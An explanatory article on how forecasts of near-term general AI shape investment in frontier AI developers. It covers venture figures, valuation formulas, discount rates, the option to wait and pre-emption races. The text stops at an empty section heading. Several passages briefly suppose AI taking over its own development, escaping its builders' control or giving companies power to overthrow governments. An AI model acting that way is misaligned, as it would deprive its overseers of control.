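# How Short AI Timelines Affect Investment and Fundraising for AI Developers

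## Who pays for frontier AI, and what a short timeline means to an investor

A short AI timeline is a forecast that general or transformative artificial intelligence (AI) will probably arrive within a few years. Such forecasts matter for fundraising because the companies that build the most capable AI models spend far more than they earn, and investors cover the difference. An investor who expects general AI in 2028 has reasons to invest and reasons to hold back that barely apply to one who expects it in 2050, and it is not obvious which reasons are stronger.

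A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Its great expense is compute, the computing capacity that goes into training and running models, and much of that bill falls due early. The developer pays for the training run, and for the many experiments before it, when it has nothing new to sell. It pays again each time a customer uses the finished model, and by then work on a successor has usually begun. Growing sales don't necessarily close the gap. Anthropic's revenue soared in the first half of 2026, yet its net loss widened to $80.7 billion from $13 billion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *AI giants’ funding ambitions test Wall Street’s appetite for risk* (2026). (A net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, so it is only a rough guide to how much a company has to raise.)

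### Where the money comes from

Venture funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, are the traditional source of funding. US venture deals totaled $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies received 82.7% of that, according to The Legal 500's *The Reactor Is Not The Science Fiction. The Cap Table Is* (2026), a lawyer's account of an investment conference. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, calls that share a record. The data firm CB Insights put the worldwide total for the same months at $698.3 billion, twice the figure a year earlier, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ. Crunchbase put it at $679 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

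The largest technology companies spend comparable amounts of their own money. Most of it is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

| Measure | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft in 2026 | Likely to equal the five companies' combined total since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | JP Morgan data in The Business Times |
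| US venture deals, January to September 2026 | $515.8 billion, of which 82.7% (about $427 billion) went to AI | The Legal 500 |
| Worldwide venture deals, January to September 2026 | $698.3 billion, of which 71% ($495.5 billion) went to AI | CB Insights data in Коммерсантъ |

AI's share of worldwide venture funding rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 53% in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026, according to World Intellectual Property Organization figures reported by the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita in *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026). A few very large rounds account for much of the rise. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the nine months that CB Insights covered, together 46% of all AI funding. In the third quarter OpenAI raised only $10 billion, and the CB Insights figures imply that AI's share of all venture funding fell from 77% in the first half to 55%.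 In the US, rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of venture dollars in the first half, as Dina (2026) reported in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. These totals therefore depend to a large extent on when two companies raise money, which limits their use as a gauge of investors' faith in AI.

Corporate investors account for roughly 88% of the dollars in US AI venture deals, according to The Legal 500, so most of this money is not venture capital in the traditional sense. (If that figure counts whole rounds in which a corporate investor took part, as such tallies often do, the corporations themselves invested less.) Many of these investors also sell to the company they invest in. A cloud provider buys shares in a developer, and the developer signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for future computing capacity, often whether or not it uses that capacity.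 The cash then returns to the cloud provider as sales, an arrangement financiers call circular financing. Some lawyers now write the compute commitment into the share purchase agreement, and the investor signs a commercial contract on the same day as the equity deal. Such a supplier can profit from the sales even if the shares disappoint, so its investment is weaker evidence of its view of timelines than a pension fund's would be.

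Lenders have a different stake because the most they can receive is their principal plus interest, however well AI turns out. A larger payoff from AI is therefore worth little to them, while any added doubt about repayment costs them directly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, has borrowed heavily to build its business. Its bond yields soared in October 2026, meaning that buyers of its debt were demanding a higher return for the risk. The Business Times quotes the fund manager Matthew Tuttle's view that the danger lies in "the next loan", both its price and how soon CoreWeave needs it.

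Public shareholders provide funding when a developer or one of its suppliers sells new shares on the stock market. A company's first such sale is its initial public offering (IPO), and in the US it must first file a document called an S-1. Anthropic made its IPO papers public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Companies that have been public for years are also raising money. In October, Meta, which had just reported its first quarterly cash burn in more than a decade, laid out plans to sell up to $97.5 billion in shares, and its share price fell by more than 11% within days. Many people who never chose to bet on AI are exposed to it through index funds. The Carson Group estimates that AI stocks supplied nearly 75% of the S&P 500's return in the first half of the year.

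The remaining source of funding is customers. Frontier developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd attributes the latest jump to Anthropic and thinks Anthropic's growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. In revenue claims like these, a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what the company booked in the past twelve months. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is largely compute. A developer can therefore multiply its revenue and still have little left for training the next model.

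### How soon, according to whom

Forecasters who disagree about timelines are sometimes predicting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though some definitions require it to outperform them. Zvi's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, lists several other events people have in mind: AI taking over AI research, the first large effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An investor could add the point when any of this becomes profitable.

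Many forecasts shortened abruptly that month, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reading internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they did not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

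If that is right, it is an early stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress speeds itself up. There are good reasons for caution, several of them METR's own. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but these were quick answers to informal Slack polls, and METR gave them very little weight. Anthropic also used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's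 hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Other evidence from the same month points to a smaller effect. OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found, on a similar metric, only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement, though its staff clearly valued the help, with many using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up at Anthropic but disputes its cause. He borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour (human or AI) raised to the power 0.55, times research compute raised to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour, progress runs about 1.46 times as fast with compute fixed, and twice as fast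 if the company also doubles its research compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute to match, and once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since the compute that researchers use for experiments is budgeted separately. Investors' money would therefore be paying for a good part of the acceleration.

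The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive settings of their model had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one of the two. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

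They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own chart of how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The runs of their older model that matched METR's estimate have a median of February 2027. Most of these methods rely on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasts have also changed a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027 after METR's report, and new evidence could partly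 reverse that change.

Zvi thinks the update went in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Naam rejects the method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks with checkable answers, while data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI show it managing much shorter tasks. From June to October, the length of task that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's earlier charts would predict. This is the best evidence for slower progress, but it includes little from Anthropic, which is where METR found the acceleration and which has not published data of the same quality.

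### Two beliefs that share a name

An investor who says that timelines are short may mean that AI companies will grow their revenue tenfold or a hundredfold within five years. Lifland and his colleagues mean that AI may soon take over its own development, and that the people who built it might lose control of it. Most investors who talk about short timelines probably hold only the first belief.

One reason is that the revenue belief assumes a continuation of growth that investors can already see, in figures like Todd's. It also fits how investors work, because they compare the price of a share with the profits it should bring, and faster revenue growth changes a number in that calculation. Transformation raises the question of whether shares will still be a claim on anything, which is hard to model in a spreadsheet. At the conference that The Legal 500 describes, speakers on a panel about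 investing in the impossible argued over subscription pricing, and one advised founders to focus on EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

People who believe AI will transform the world also tend to fear it. Those who become convinced that AI companies could soon have the power to overthrow governments seldom conclude that they should simply own more of those companies. People who want AI development to slow down have worried about investors who accept short timelines, dismiss the danger and rush money into the race. Such investors exist, but they are probably rare. This argument is based on how people react, not on a count of investors, and those who ask researchers about timelines may be more worried than average to begin with.

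Investors who expect AI revenue to grow very fast do not always fund frontier developers either. Most venture firms are too small to matter in a round of tens of billions of dollars, so those that hold this view often back start-ups that build products on a developer's model. The founder of one such company told Rzeczpospolita that investors were starting to look beyond models and infrastructure for firms that can make money from AI in particular industries. Some of that money still reaches the developers, because the start-ups pay to use their models.

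An investor can take the warnings seriously and still buy shares in an AI developer. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price, two weeks after METR's report. The Business Times opinion piece *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls buying them both perverse and sensible, reasoning that buyers profit if the fears are overblown and that nothing will matter if the fears are right. This argument holds for human extinction, but it leaves out the cases in between, where AI transforms the economy, humanity survives, and the gains go to someone other than Anthropic's shareholders.

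Short timelines can make an AI developer both more and less attractive to investors. Profits that arrive sooner are worth more today, because investors reduce the value of future profits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate, which depends partly on the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation). If general AI can do most intellectual work, the profits may also be far larger than those of any earlier technology. But a developer may have less time to earn back what it has spent, and less assurance that it will be the one to profit. Rivals may reach the same point within months. Competing products may become so alike that buyers choose on price and sellers lose their profit, which is called commoditisation. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may speed this up. A government may intervene, or the technology may do serious harm.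 A lender, a chip supplier and a buyer of newly listed shares may weigh these possibilities differently.

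## How an earlier arrival date changes what a developer is worth

An investor can weigh the good and bad effects of a short timeline together by working out what a developer is worth today if it is trying to reach general AI. A simple formula is enough:

V = q × π × a(D) / (1 + r)^T − K(T)

V is the value today of backing the developer until general AI arrives, T years from now. Someone will then earn a profit of π a year for D years, until competitors catch up, and q is the chance that this developer earns it. The discount rate is r. K(T) is the cash the developer burns before general AI arrives, also discounted to today.

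The annuity factor a(D) = (1 − (1 + r)^−D) / r converts D years of equal yearly profits into a single sum on the day of arrival. At a discount rate of 15%, with profits received at the end of each year, one year of profit counts as 0.87 years' worth, five years count as 3.35, and a lead that never ends counts as only 6.67. Dividing by (1 + r)^T then gives the sum's value today. Similarly, a steady burn until arrival has a cost today of a(T) times the yearly amount.

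If V is below zero, the developer isn't worth funding at any share price. If V is above zero, it is the highest pre-money valuation an investor should accept. The formula is crude: it assumes one prize and one winner, and counts ordinary sales only where they reduce the burn.

### The same company at three years and at ten

Take an investor who uses a discount rate of 15% and expects general AI to earn its owner $500 billion a year for five years. The developer she is looking at has a 10% chance of winning that prize and burns $20 billion a year until then. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

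On the day of arrival, the developer's chance of the prize is worth 0.10 × $500 billion × 3.35, or about $168 billion. If arrival is three years away, the chance is worth $110 billion today and the burn costs $46 billion, so V is about $65 billion. If arrival is ten years away, the chance is worth $41 billion and the burn costs $100 billion, so V is about −$59 billion. With these numbers, V is zero when arrival is a little under six years away.

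| Arrival | Length of lead | Prize, discounted | Burn, discounted | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 years | $110 billion | $46 billion | +$65 billion |
| 3 years | 1 year | $29 billion | $46 billion | −$17 billion |
| 5 years | 5 years | $83 billion | $67 billion | +$16 billion |
| 10 years | 5 years | $41 billion | $100 billion | −$59 billion |
| 10 years | Endless | $82 billion | $100 billion | −$18 billion |

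An early arrival date can therefore make a developer worth funding, but not if rivals catch up too quickly. If they catch up after one year instead of five, the three-year case drops from +$65 billion to −$17 billion. The lead has to last about twenty months for the investor to break even. (The section on price competition covers how long leads last in practice.) The ten-year case stays below zero even if the lead never ends.

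Moving arrival from ten years to three multiplies the discounted prize by 1.15^7, or about 2.7. People who expect general AI soon often also expect several companies to reach it at nearly the same time, which would lower both the chance of winning, q, and the length of the lead, D. To outweigh the gain from the earlier date, q × a(D) has to fall by more than a factor of 2.7. Cutting the lead from five years to one is enough by itself, since a(D) falls by a factor of 3.9. Cutting it to two years is not enough by itself, but it is if the chance of winning also falls from 10% to 7%.

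This comparison leaves out the burn, which is $55 billion lower if arrival is three years away rather than ten. That saving exceeds the whole discounted prize in the ten-year case, so the three-year developer would be worth more than the ten-year one even if its prize were zero. It would still lose money, though, so a more useful test is the probability of winning at which V reaches zero. With a five-year lead, that break-even probability is about 4% if arrival is three years away and 24% if it is ten.

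T is also the date when profits start, which may be well after the AI exists. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but a company that has one still has to turn it into something customers pay for. If that takes two years, a three-year timeline becomes a five-year one and V falls from $65 billion to $16 billion.

The cash burn in the example may be too low for the largest developers. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI projected a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, or about $56 billion a year, in a private presentation. At that rate, the three-year case is worth about −$17 billion even with a five-year lead, and it needs an 11.5% chance of winning to break even.

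Anthropic may be in an easier position. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reports in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026) that $72 billion of the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was a non-cash charge on a convertible bond, and that the company claims an operating profit in the most recent quarter. Compute fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. If ordinary sales cover the whole burn, K is zero and V is positive at any date, so a long timeline only makes the prize smaller. The arrival date therefore matters most to developers that still depend on investors' cash. Anthropic could become one of them again if its sales disappoint, because it has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute.

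### Which discount rate

Peterson's paper shows how much the discount rate matters in a standard valuation that leaves out AGI. He started with the valuations at which investors bought into OpenAI in March 2026 ($852 billion) and Anthropic in May ($965 billion), then calculated the annual revenue each company would need in ten years to justify them. He assumed that 25% of revenue would eventually be free cash flow and that each company would keep its position after year ten. At a 15% discount rate, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. At 10%, they would need $571 billion and $638 billion.

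He also tried a five-year horizon, which approximates a shorter timeline. At the 15% rate, the required revenue fell to $727 billion for OpenAI and $815 billion for Anthropic, a little over half of the ten-year figures. But OpenAI's sales would have to grow by 98% a year instead of 49%, and Anthropic's by 77% instead of 41%. Investors who believe in the nearer date are therefore counting on less revenue but much faster growth.

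There is no agreed discount rate for AI developers. In October, Damodaran valued Anthropic's shares at $1.475 trillion using a rate of 9.74%, which many readers told him was too low. He replied in NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* that US shares as a whole offered an expected return of 8.99%. He argued that if investors demanded 15% from the average company, shares would sell for about 7.5 times earnings, but they sell for nearly 20 times. He accounts separately for the risk that Anthropic fails, which he puts at 10%.

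The same advice applies to the formula. Because q already includes the chance of losing the race, an investor who also raises r for that risk counts it twice. At a discount rate of 9.74%, the example gives +$94 billion for the three-year date and −$49 billion for the ten-year date. The signs stay the same, but moving arrival from ten years to three multiplies the discounted prize by only 1.9 instead of 2.7, since a shorter timeline adds more value for investors who discount the future heavily.

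Short timelines may also raise the discount rate. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest, and economists generally expect real interest rates to rise with expected growth. The section on interest rates and share prices covers whether rates have risen for this reason. If the near date comes with a discount rate of 25% instead of 15%, the three-year case is worth about $30 billion, less than half as much as before. Its value falls to zero at a rate of about 46%.

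When discount rates rise, later payoffs lose more value than earlier ones. In September 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.75% to 5.29%, one of the larger monthly moves since 1962 (Damodaran 2026, *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*). If an investor who discounts at 15% adds that rise to her rate, a payoff three years away loses 1.4% of its value and one ten years away loses 4.6%.

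An average discount rate also leaves out how much the investor will need the money when it arrives. If AI makes everyone rich, a dollar of profit will matter less to her than a dollar does now. If AI takes her job while its owners do well, that dollar will matter more, which gives her a reason to own the shares even at a poor expected return. It's unclear which effect is larger.

### Investors who cannot wait

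A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years. In the example, a developer that reaches general AI in three years earns its profits in years four to eight, so a new fund can collect all of them. A fund with six years left collects only three of the five years of profits, so its V is $29 billion instead of $65 billion. If general AI is ten years away, the profits come in years eleven to fifteen, and even a new fund collects none.

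A fund can still make money in that case by selling its stake to a more patient investor, but the price depends on what the buyer believes about timelines. Most investors in frontier developers are in this position even without general AI, since about three quarters of the value in Peterson's calculation comes from cash that arrives after year ten.

A stock market listing makes selling much easier but doesn't make the price more certain. The market valued Anthropic at $1.76 trillion after it listed and at $1.61 trillion the next day, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* The newspaper also notes that Amazon's shares have returned 32% a year over 29 years but lost 90% between 1999 and 2001. A fund that bought at the peak and had to close in 2001 would have lost nearly all its investment, even though it was right about the company.

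Some investors have asked for contracts that shorten their wait. Peterson cites Axios reports that outside investors in OpenAI's Deployment Company, which helps businesses install AI, would get a return of at least 17.5% and could leave after five years with a guarantee from OpenAI. The cost to OpenAI isn't clear from the available terms, but the arrangement moves some of the risk of a late arrival from the investors to the developer.

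The formula ignores investors' ability to stop paying. Suppose an investor thinks arrival in three years and in ten are equally likely, and that she will know which it is by year three. If she has to fund the developer to the end in either case, her expected value is about $3 billion. If she can stop after year three, it is about $9 billion, because she avoids seven more years of burn that a payoff in year ten wouldn't cover. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) points out that a standard discounted cash flow valuation assigns no value to the right to defer, expand or abandon a project. An investor who is unsure about timelines therefore has a reason to fund developers in stages, though long contracts for computing capacity limit her ability to stop.

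Naudé adds sudden breakthroughs and backlashes to a model of this kind, in which the investment is the pursuit of AGI itself. The best amount of time and money to put in depends on how large and frequent these jumps are, and it may be more than most private entrepreneurs can afford. This is at least consistent with large corporations providing most of the money for frontier AI today.

### How large the prize might be

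The yearly profit π is the size of a market times the developer's share of it times the developer's profit margin, and estimates of the market's size vary widely. With a 10% chance of winning and a five-year lead, π has to be at least $207 billion a year if arrival is three years away, and $1.2 trillion if it is ten years away.

Peterson considers three sizes for the worldwide market for AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI does from start to finish: $2 trillion, $5 trillion and $10 trillion. At a 25% margin, a profit of $207 billion requires about 41% of the smallest market. A profit of $1.2 trillion requires revenue more than twice the size of the smallest market, or nearly all of the $5 trillion one. So an investor with a three-year timeline may need the developer to win only a good part of the software market, while an investor with a ten-year timeline needs it to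 take over a large part of the work that people now pay other people to do.

Selling completed work may earn thinner margins than selling software. Peterson compares ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions, with the consulting firm Accenture. After spending on property and equipment, ServiceNow turns 34.5% of its revenue into cash, while Accenture turns 15.6%. A developer that moved from software to completed work would have a bigger market but might keep less of each dollar.

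The lowest figure for π comes from a reported contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that the two companies agreed to define AGI as the point at which it generates at least $100 billion in profits. Spread over five years, that is $20 billion a year, and a 10% chance of reaching it three years from now is worth about $4 billion today. A developer could reach AGI by this definition and still earn far less than its investors need.

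Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, estimates that a price of $1.4 trillion, at 25 times earnings, would require lasting profit of about $56 billion a year. Damodaran expects $1 trillion of revenue by 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%, or about $275 billion a year before tax. That would be enough in the three-year case but far too little in the ten-year case. At the top of the range, SpaceX claimed a total market of $26 trillion when it went public, which Damodaran called "fiction", according to Webull.

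Damodaran has been skeptical of such claims for years. In *The Big Market Delusion*, Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argued that big markets attract overconfident founders and venture capitalists, which leads to collective overpricing and then a correction, and used e-commerce, online advertising and cannabis as examples. Damodaran (2019) noted that Uber estimated its own market at more than $6 trillion. Uber listed that year at $82 billion, and its shares have since returned 8% a year, according to Business Standard. That return is respectable, but far less than a company that had captured a market of that size would have earned.

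In the formula, the delusion appears when the chances of winning add up to more than 100%. For example, five groups of investors might each believe that their developer has a 30% chance of being the only winner, though those chances total 150%. By a rough calculation from Peterson's numbers, the higher prices under discussion in the autumn of 2026, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, would require the two companies to collect 107% of a $5 trillion market in his 15% case. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, they would need only 28%. Investors paying those prices may not be deluded, but they are relying on generous assumptions about rates and margins or on a very large market.

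Estimates of Anthropic's value differ by a factor of ten. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports that New Constructs, a research firm, thinks a $2 trillion valuation would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 and that Anthropic may be worth $144 billion. e15's *Koupit IPO Anthropic?* reports that Damodaran's scenarios run from −$373 billion to more than $4 trillion. Shareholders cannot lose more than they put in, so lenders and suppliers would bear most of a negative value. Damodaran later lowered his central estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share against an IPO price of $83. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports that being so close to a banker's price "terrifies" him.

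Phalippou doubts that these exercises are much use, because the results depend far more on the inputs than on the arithmetic, and nobody has the evidence to assign probabilities to those inputs. He is right that nobody should trust a price the formula produces. The formula is more useful for working out what an investor would have to believe to accept a given price.

### A tiny chance of an enormous prize

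Some people argue that this arithmetic doesn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be worth so much that even a small chance of owning it justifies any price. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, Sergey describes the reasoning that if AGI could be worth a quadrillion dollars, any investment that leads to it is worth making. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which any finite sacrifice is worth making for the smallest chance of an infinite reward, as Not Boring's *Infinity Missions* puts it.

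But a company's profits are finite, so the chance cannot be arbitrarily small. If a developer that burns $20 billion a year has a one in a thousand chance of winning a five-year lead, the prize has to be at least $21 trillion a year to justify the investment when arrival is three years away. When arrival is ten years away, the prize has to be about $121 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world economy. Assuming a bigger prize doesn't solve the problem, because the chance of keeping the money probably shrinks as the prize grows. Governments may let a company's owners keep $500 billion a year in profit, but they are unlikely to let them keep most of the world's income. Investors also lose the prize if AI causes a catastrophe, a risk covered in its own section.

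Sergey estimates the chance that a bet on an AI company pays off by multiplying five probabilities: 70% that AGI arrives by 2040 from a company that exists today, 20% that the investor picks the right one of five, 80% that humanity survives, 90% that money still means something, and 20% that governments let investors keep enough to justify any amount of investment. The result is about 2%. He thinks the bet still has a positive expected value because the prize would be so large, but wonders how much of their own money people would stake on it for years or decades.

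The last of his conditions is probably too strict. Shareholders who kept a thousandth of a quadrillion dollars would still have a trillion, so there is a good chance of a moderate payoff as well as a small chance of a vast one. If the 2% is right, the developer in the example needs a prize of about $1 trillion a year with a three-year timeline, compared with $6 trillion a year with a ten-year one. A nearer date may also raise the odds, since companies that don't exist yet have less time to overtake the ones investors can buy today.

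An investor who bought all five companies wouldn't have to pick the winner, and her chance of a payoff would rise from 2% to 10%. She would also have to pay for all five and cover their cash burn, so her expected return wouldn't improve, but she would be less likely to end up with nothing.

How much to invest is a separate question from whether the bet is good. An investor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over the long run can size her bets with the Kelly rule. Under this rule, if a bet either pays off or loses the whole stake, the share of her wealth she stakes is never larger than her chance of winning. With a 2% chance, she should invest at most 2% of her wealth, however big the prize is. This seems like the best answer to the claim that any amount of investment is worth it.

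Very small chances are also hard to estimate. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can learn to reason about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but mostly get confused near 1 in a billion. An investor whose estimate of q is off by a factor of ten will misjudge the value of the prize by the same factor, and she won't be able to detect the error from experience.

The argument for investing in AI developers doesn't have to rely on tiny chances, though. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that investment is "certainly justified" for anyone who takes seriously the possibility of AGI and superintelligence within a few years, but also that it is incredibly dangerous and shouldn't be happening, according to openparliament.ca. His claim about the investment depends on a substantial chance and a near date, the conditions under which the formula gives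 a positive V.

Probably few investors have been betting on a small chance of an enormous payoff from AGI. *Finance and AI Timelines* compared three companies when OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, $32 billion. It argues that all three had similar odds of building an AGI worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, so the differences in valuation must have come from their chances of becoming ordinary technology giants. If the AGI payoff were worth $50 trillion today, Safe Superintelligence's valuation would imply a chance of less than one in a thousand of achieving it.

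Anthropic's valuation has since risen 26-fold to $1.61 trillion, and there is now more evidence that it can sell its products. The formula gives about $1.06 trillion for a developer with a three-year timeline, a five-year lead and a 100% chance of winning $500 billion a year. Investors who buy at the higher valuation must expect a bigger prize, a longer lead, or large profits from ordinary sales. Ordinary sales are the most likely explanation, since the company already has them.

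## Investing now or waiting when rivals are racing

An investor who decides that a developer is worth funding still has to decide when to fund it, because investing now can be better than never investing but worse than investing next year. Economists call the freedom to delay the option to wait, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

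The option to wait is valuable when a company can't recover what it spends and can learn by waiting, as Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). Both conditions hold in AI development. A developer can't recover the money it spent on a training run that produced a disappointing model, and it can learn more about customers, prices and what models can do by waiting a year. Computing power also gets cheaper, so the same run should cost less next year.

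The economist Jinhua Zhao gives an example in which the cost doesn't fall. A company can build a project that costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal chances. At a 10% discount rate, the average of $10 a year is worth $100, so investing now yields an expected $16. By next year the company will know which case it is in, and it can build only in the good one, which is worth a net $66. A half chance of $66 a year from now is worth $30 today, so the company should wait.

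In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) simulated projects whose benefits and costs both change unpredictably and found that, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs. In Pindyck's model of irreversible investment, even moderate uncertainty about demand greatly reduces the best amount of capacity to build.

### When delay can lose the prize

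These calculations assume that the opportunity will still exist next year, which it may not if rivals are working toward the same prize. Let V be the value of the prize to the developer before costs (the V in the earlier formula was net of them), and let K be the cost of pursuing it. Investing now is worth V − K. Waiting a year is worth

((1 − h)V − (1 − d)K) / (1 + r)

where h is the chance that the delay loses the prize, d is the fall in cost over the year, and r is the discount rate.

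Suppose a prize is worth $100 billion and costs $80 billion to pursue now. Waiting a year cuts the cost by 30%, and the discount rate is 15%. Investing now yields $20 billion. Waiting yields $38 billion in present value if the prize is sure to be there next year, but only an expected $12 billion if there is a 30% chance that the developer pays the cost and loses the prize. The two choices are equal when that chance is 21%.

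Short timelines matter because they raise h. Suppose a rival has the same chance of winning in each year that nobody has won yet, and would take M years on average. Delaying by a year then cuts the developer's chance of being first by a fraction 1 − e^(−1/M), which is about 10% if M is ten years and 28% if M is three. The developer in the example should wait if M is ten years and invest now if it is three.

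| Assumption about waiting | Waiting is better if h is below | Which means M is above |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 30%, and the developer spends the money even if the prize has gone | 21% | 4.2 years |
| Cost falls 60%, and the developer spends the money even if the prize has gone | 45% | 1.7 years |
| Cost falls 30%, and the developer keeps its money if the prize has gone | 48% | 1.5 years |

The last row shows how much the decision depends on whether a developer can tell that it has lost. If a rival's victory is obvious, a developer that waited misses the prize but avoids the expense, and even a three-year timeline doesn't justify rushing. If rivals keep their best models secret, the developer may not find out until it has spent the money.

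Investors face a similar choice between funding rounds, except that waiting usually means paying a higher price. Those who waited for Anthropic's stock market listing because they wanted proof that it could sell its products took less risk but missed the 26-fold rise in its valuation.

### How rivals bring the spending forward

The chance of losing the prize also depends on what rivals expect each other to do. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Each would like to wait until the technology is cheap but also wants to adopt it first. Investing early to adopt before a rival does is called pre-emption.

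For example, suppose the first of two companies to invest gets a prize worth $100 billion and the other gets nothing. Investing costs $200 billion today, and the cost falls by 30% a year. With the same 15% discount rate, a company with no rival would wait five or six years and gain about $33 billion in today's money. With a rival, if one company plans to invest in year five, the other does better by investing a month earlier, and then the first does better by moving a month before that. This continues until the first to invest only breaks even, just under two years from now. Competition therefore brings the investment forward by more than three years and eliminates the $33 billion gain.

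The result changes a lot if second place is worth something. If the loser gets $20 billion in today's money, the race stops just under three years from now, when going first is also worth $20 billion. If the loser gets more than $33 billion, neither firm would hurry. This fits Fudenberg and Tirole's finding that both firms may wait if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. They also found that the threat of pre-emption leaves two firms with equal profits, but that this doesn't generally hold for more than two firms. The example is therefore only a rough guide to an industry with several frontier developers.

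In some patent races, a small head start can also make rivals give up, according to Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. This depends on whether the rivals can leapfrog the leader. AI developers have often leapfrogged each other so far, and Anthropic's recent growth is one example. If AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI, the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody could overtake it, and investors would then have little reason to fund anyone else.

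### A contest for one prize

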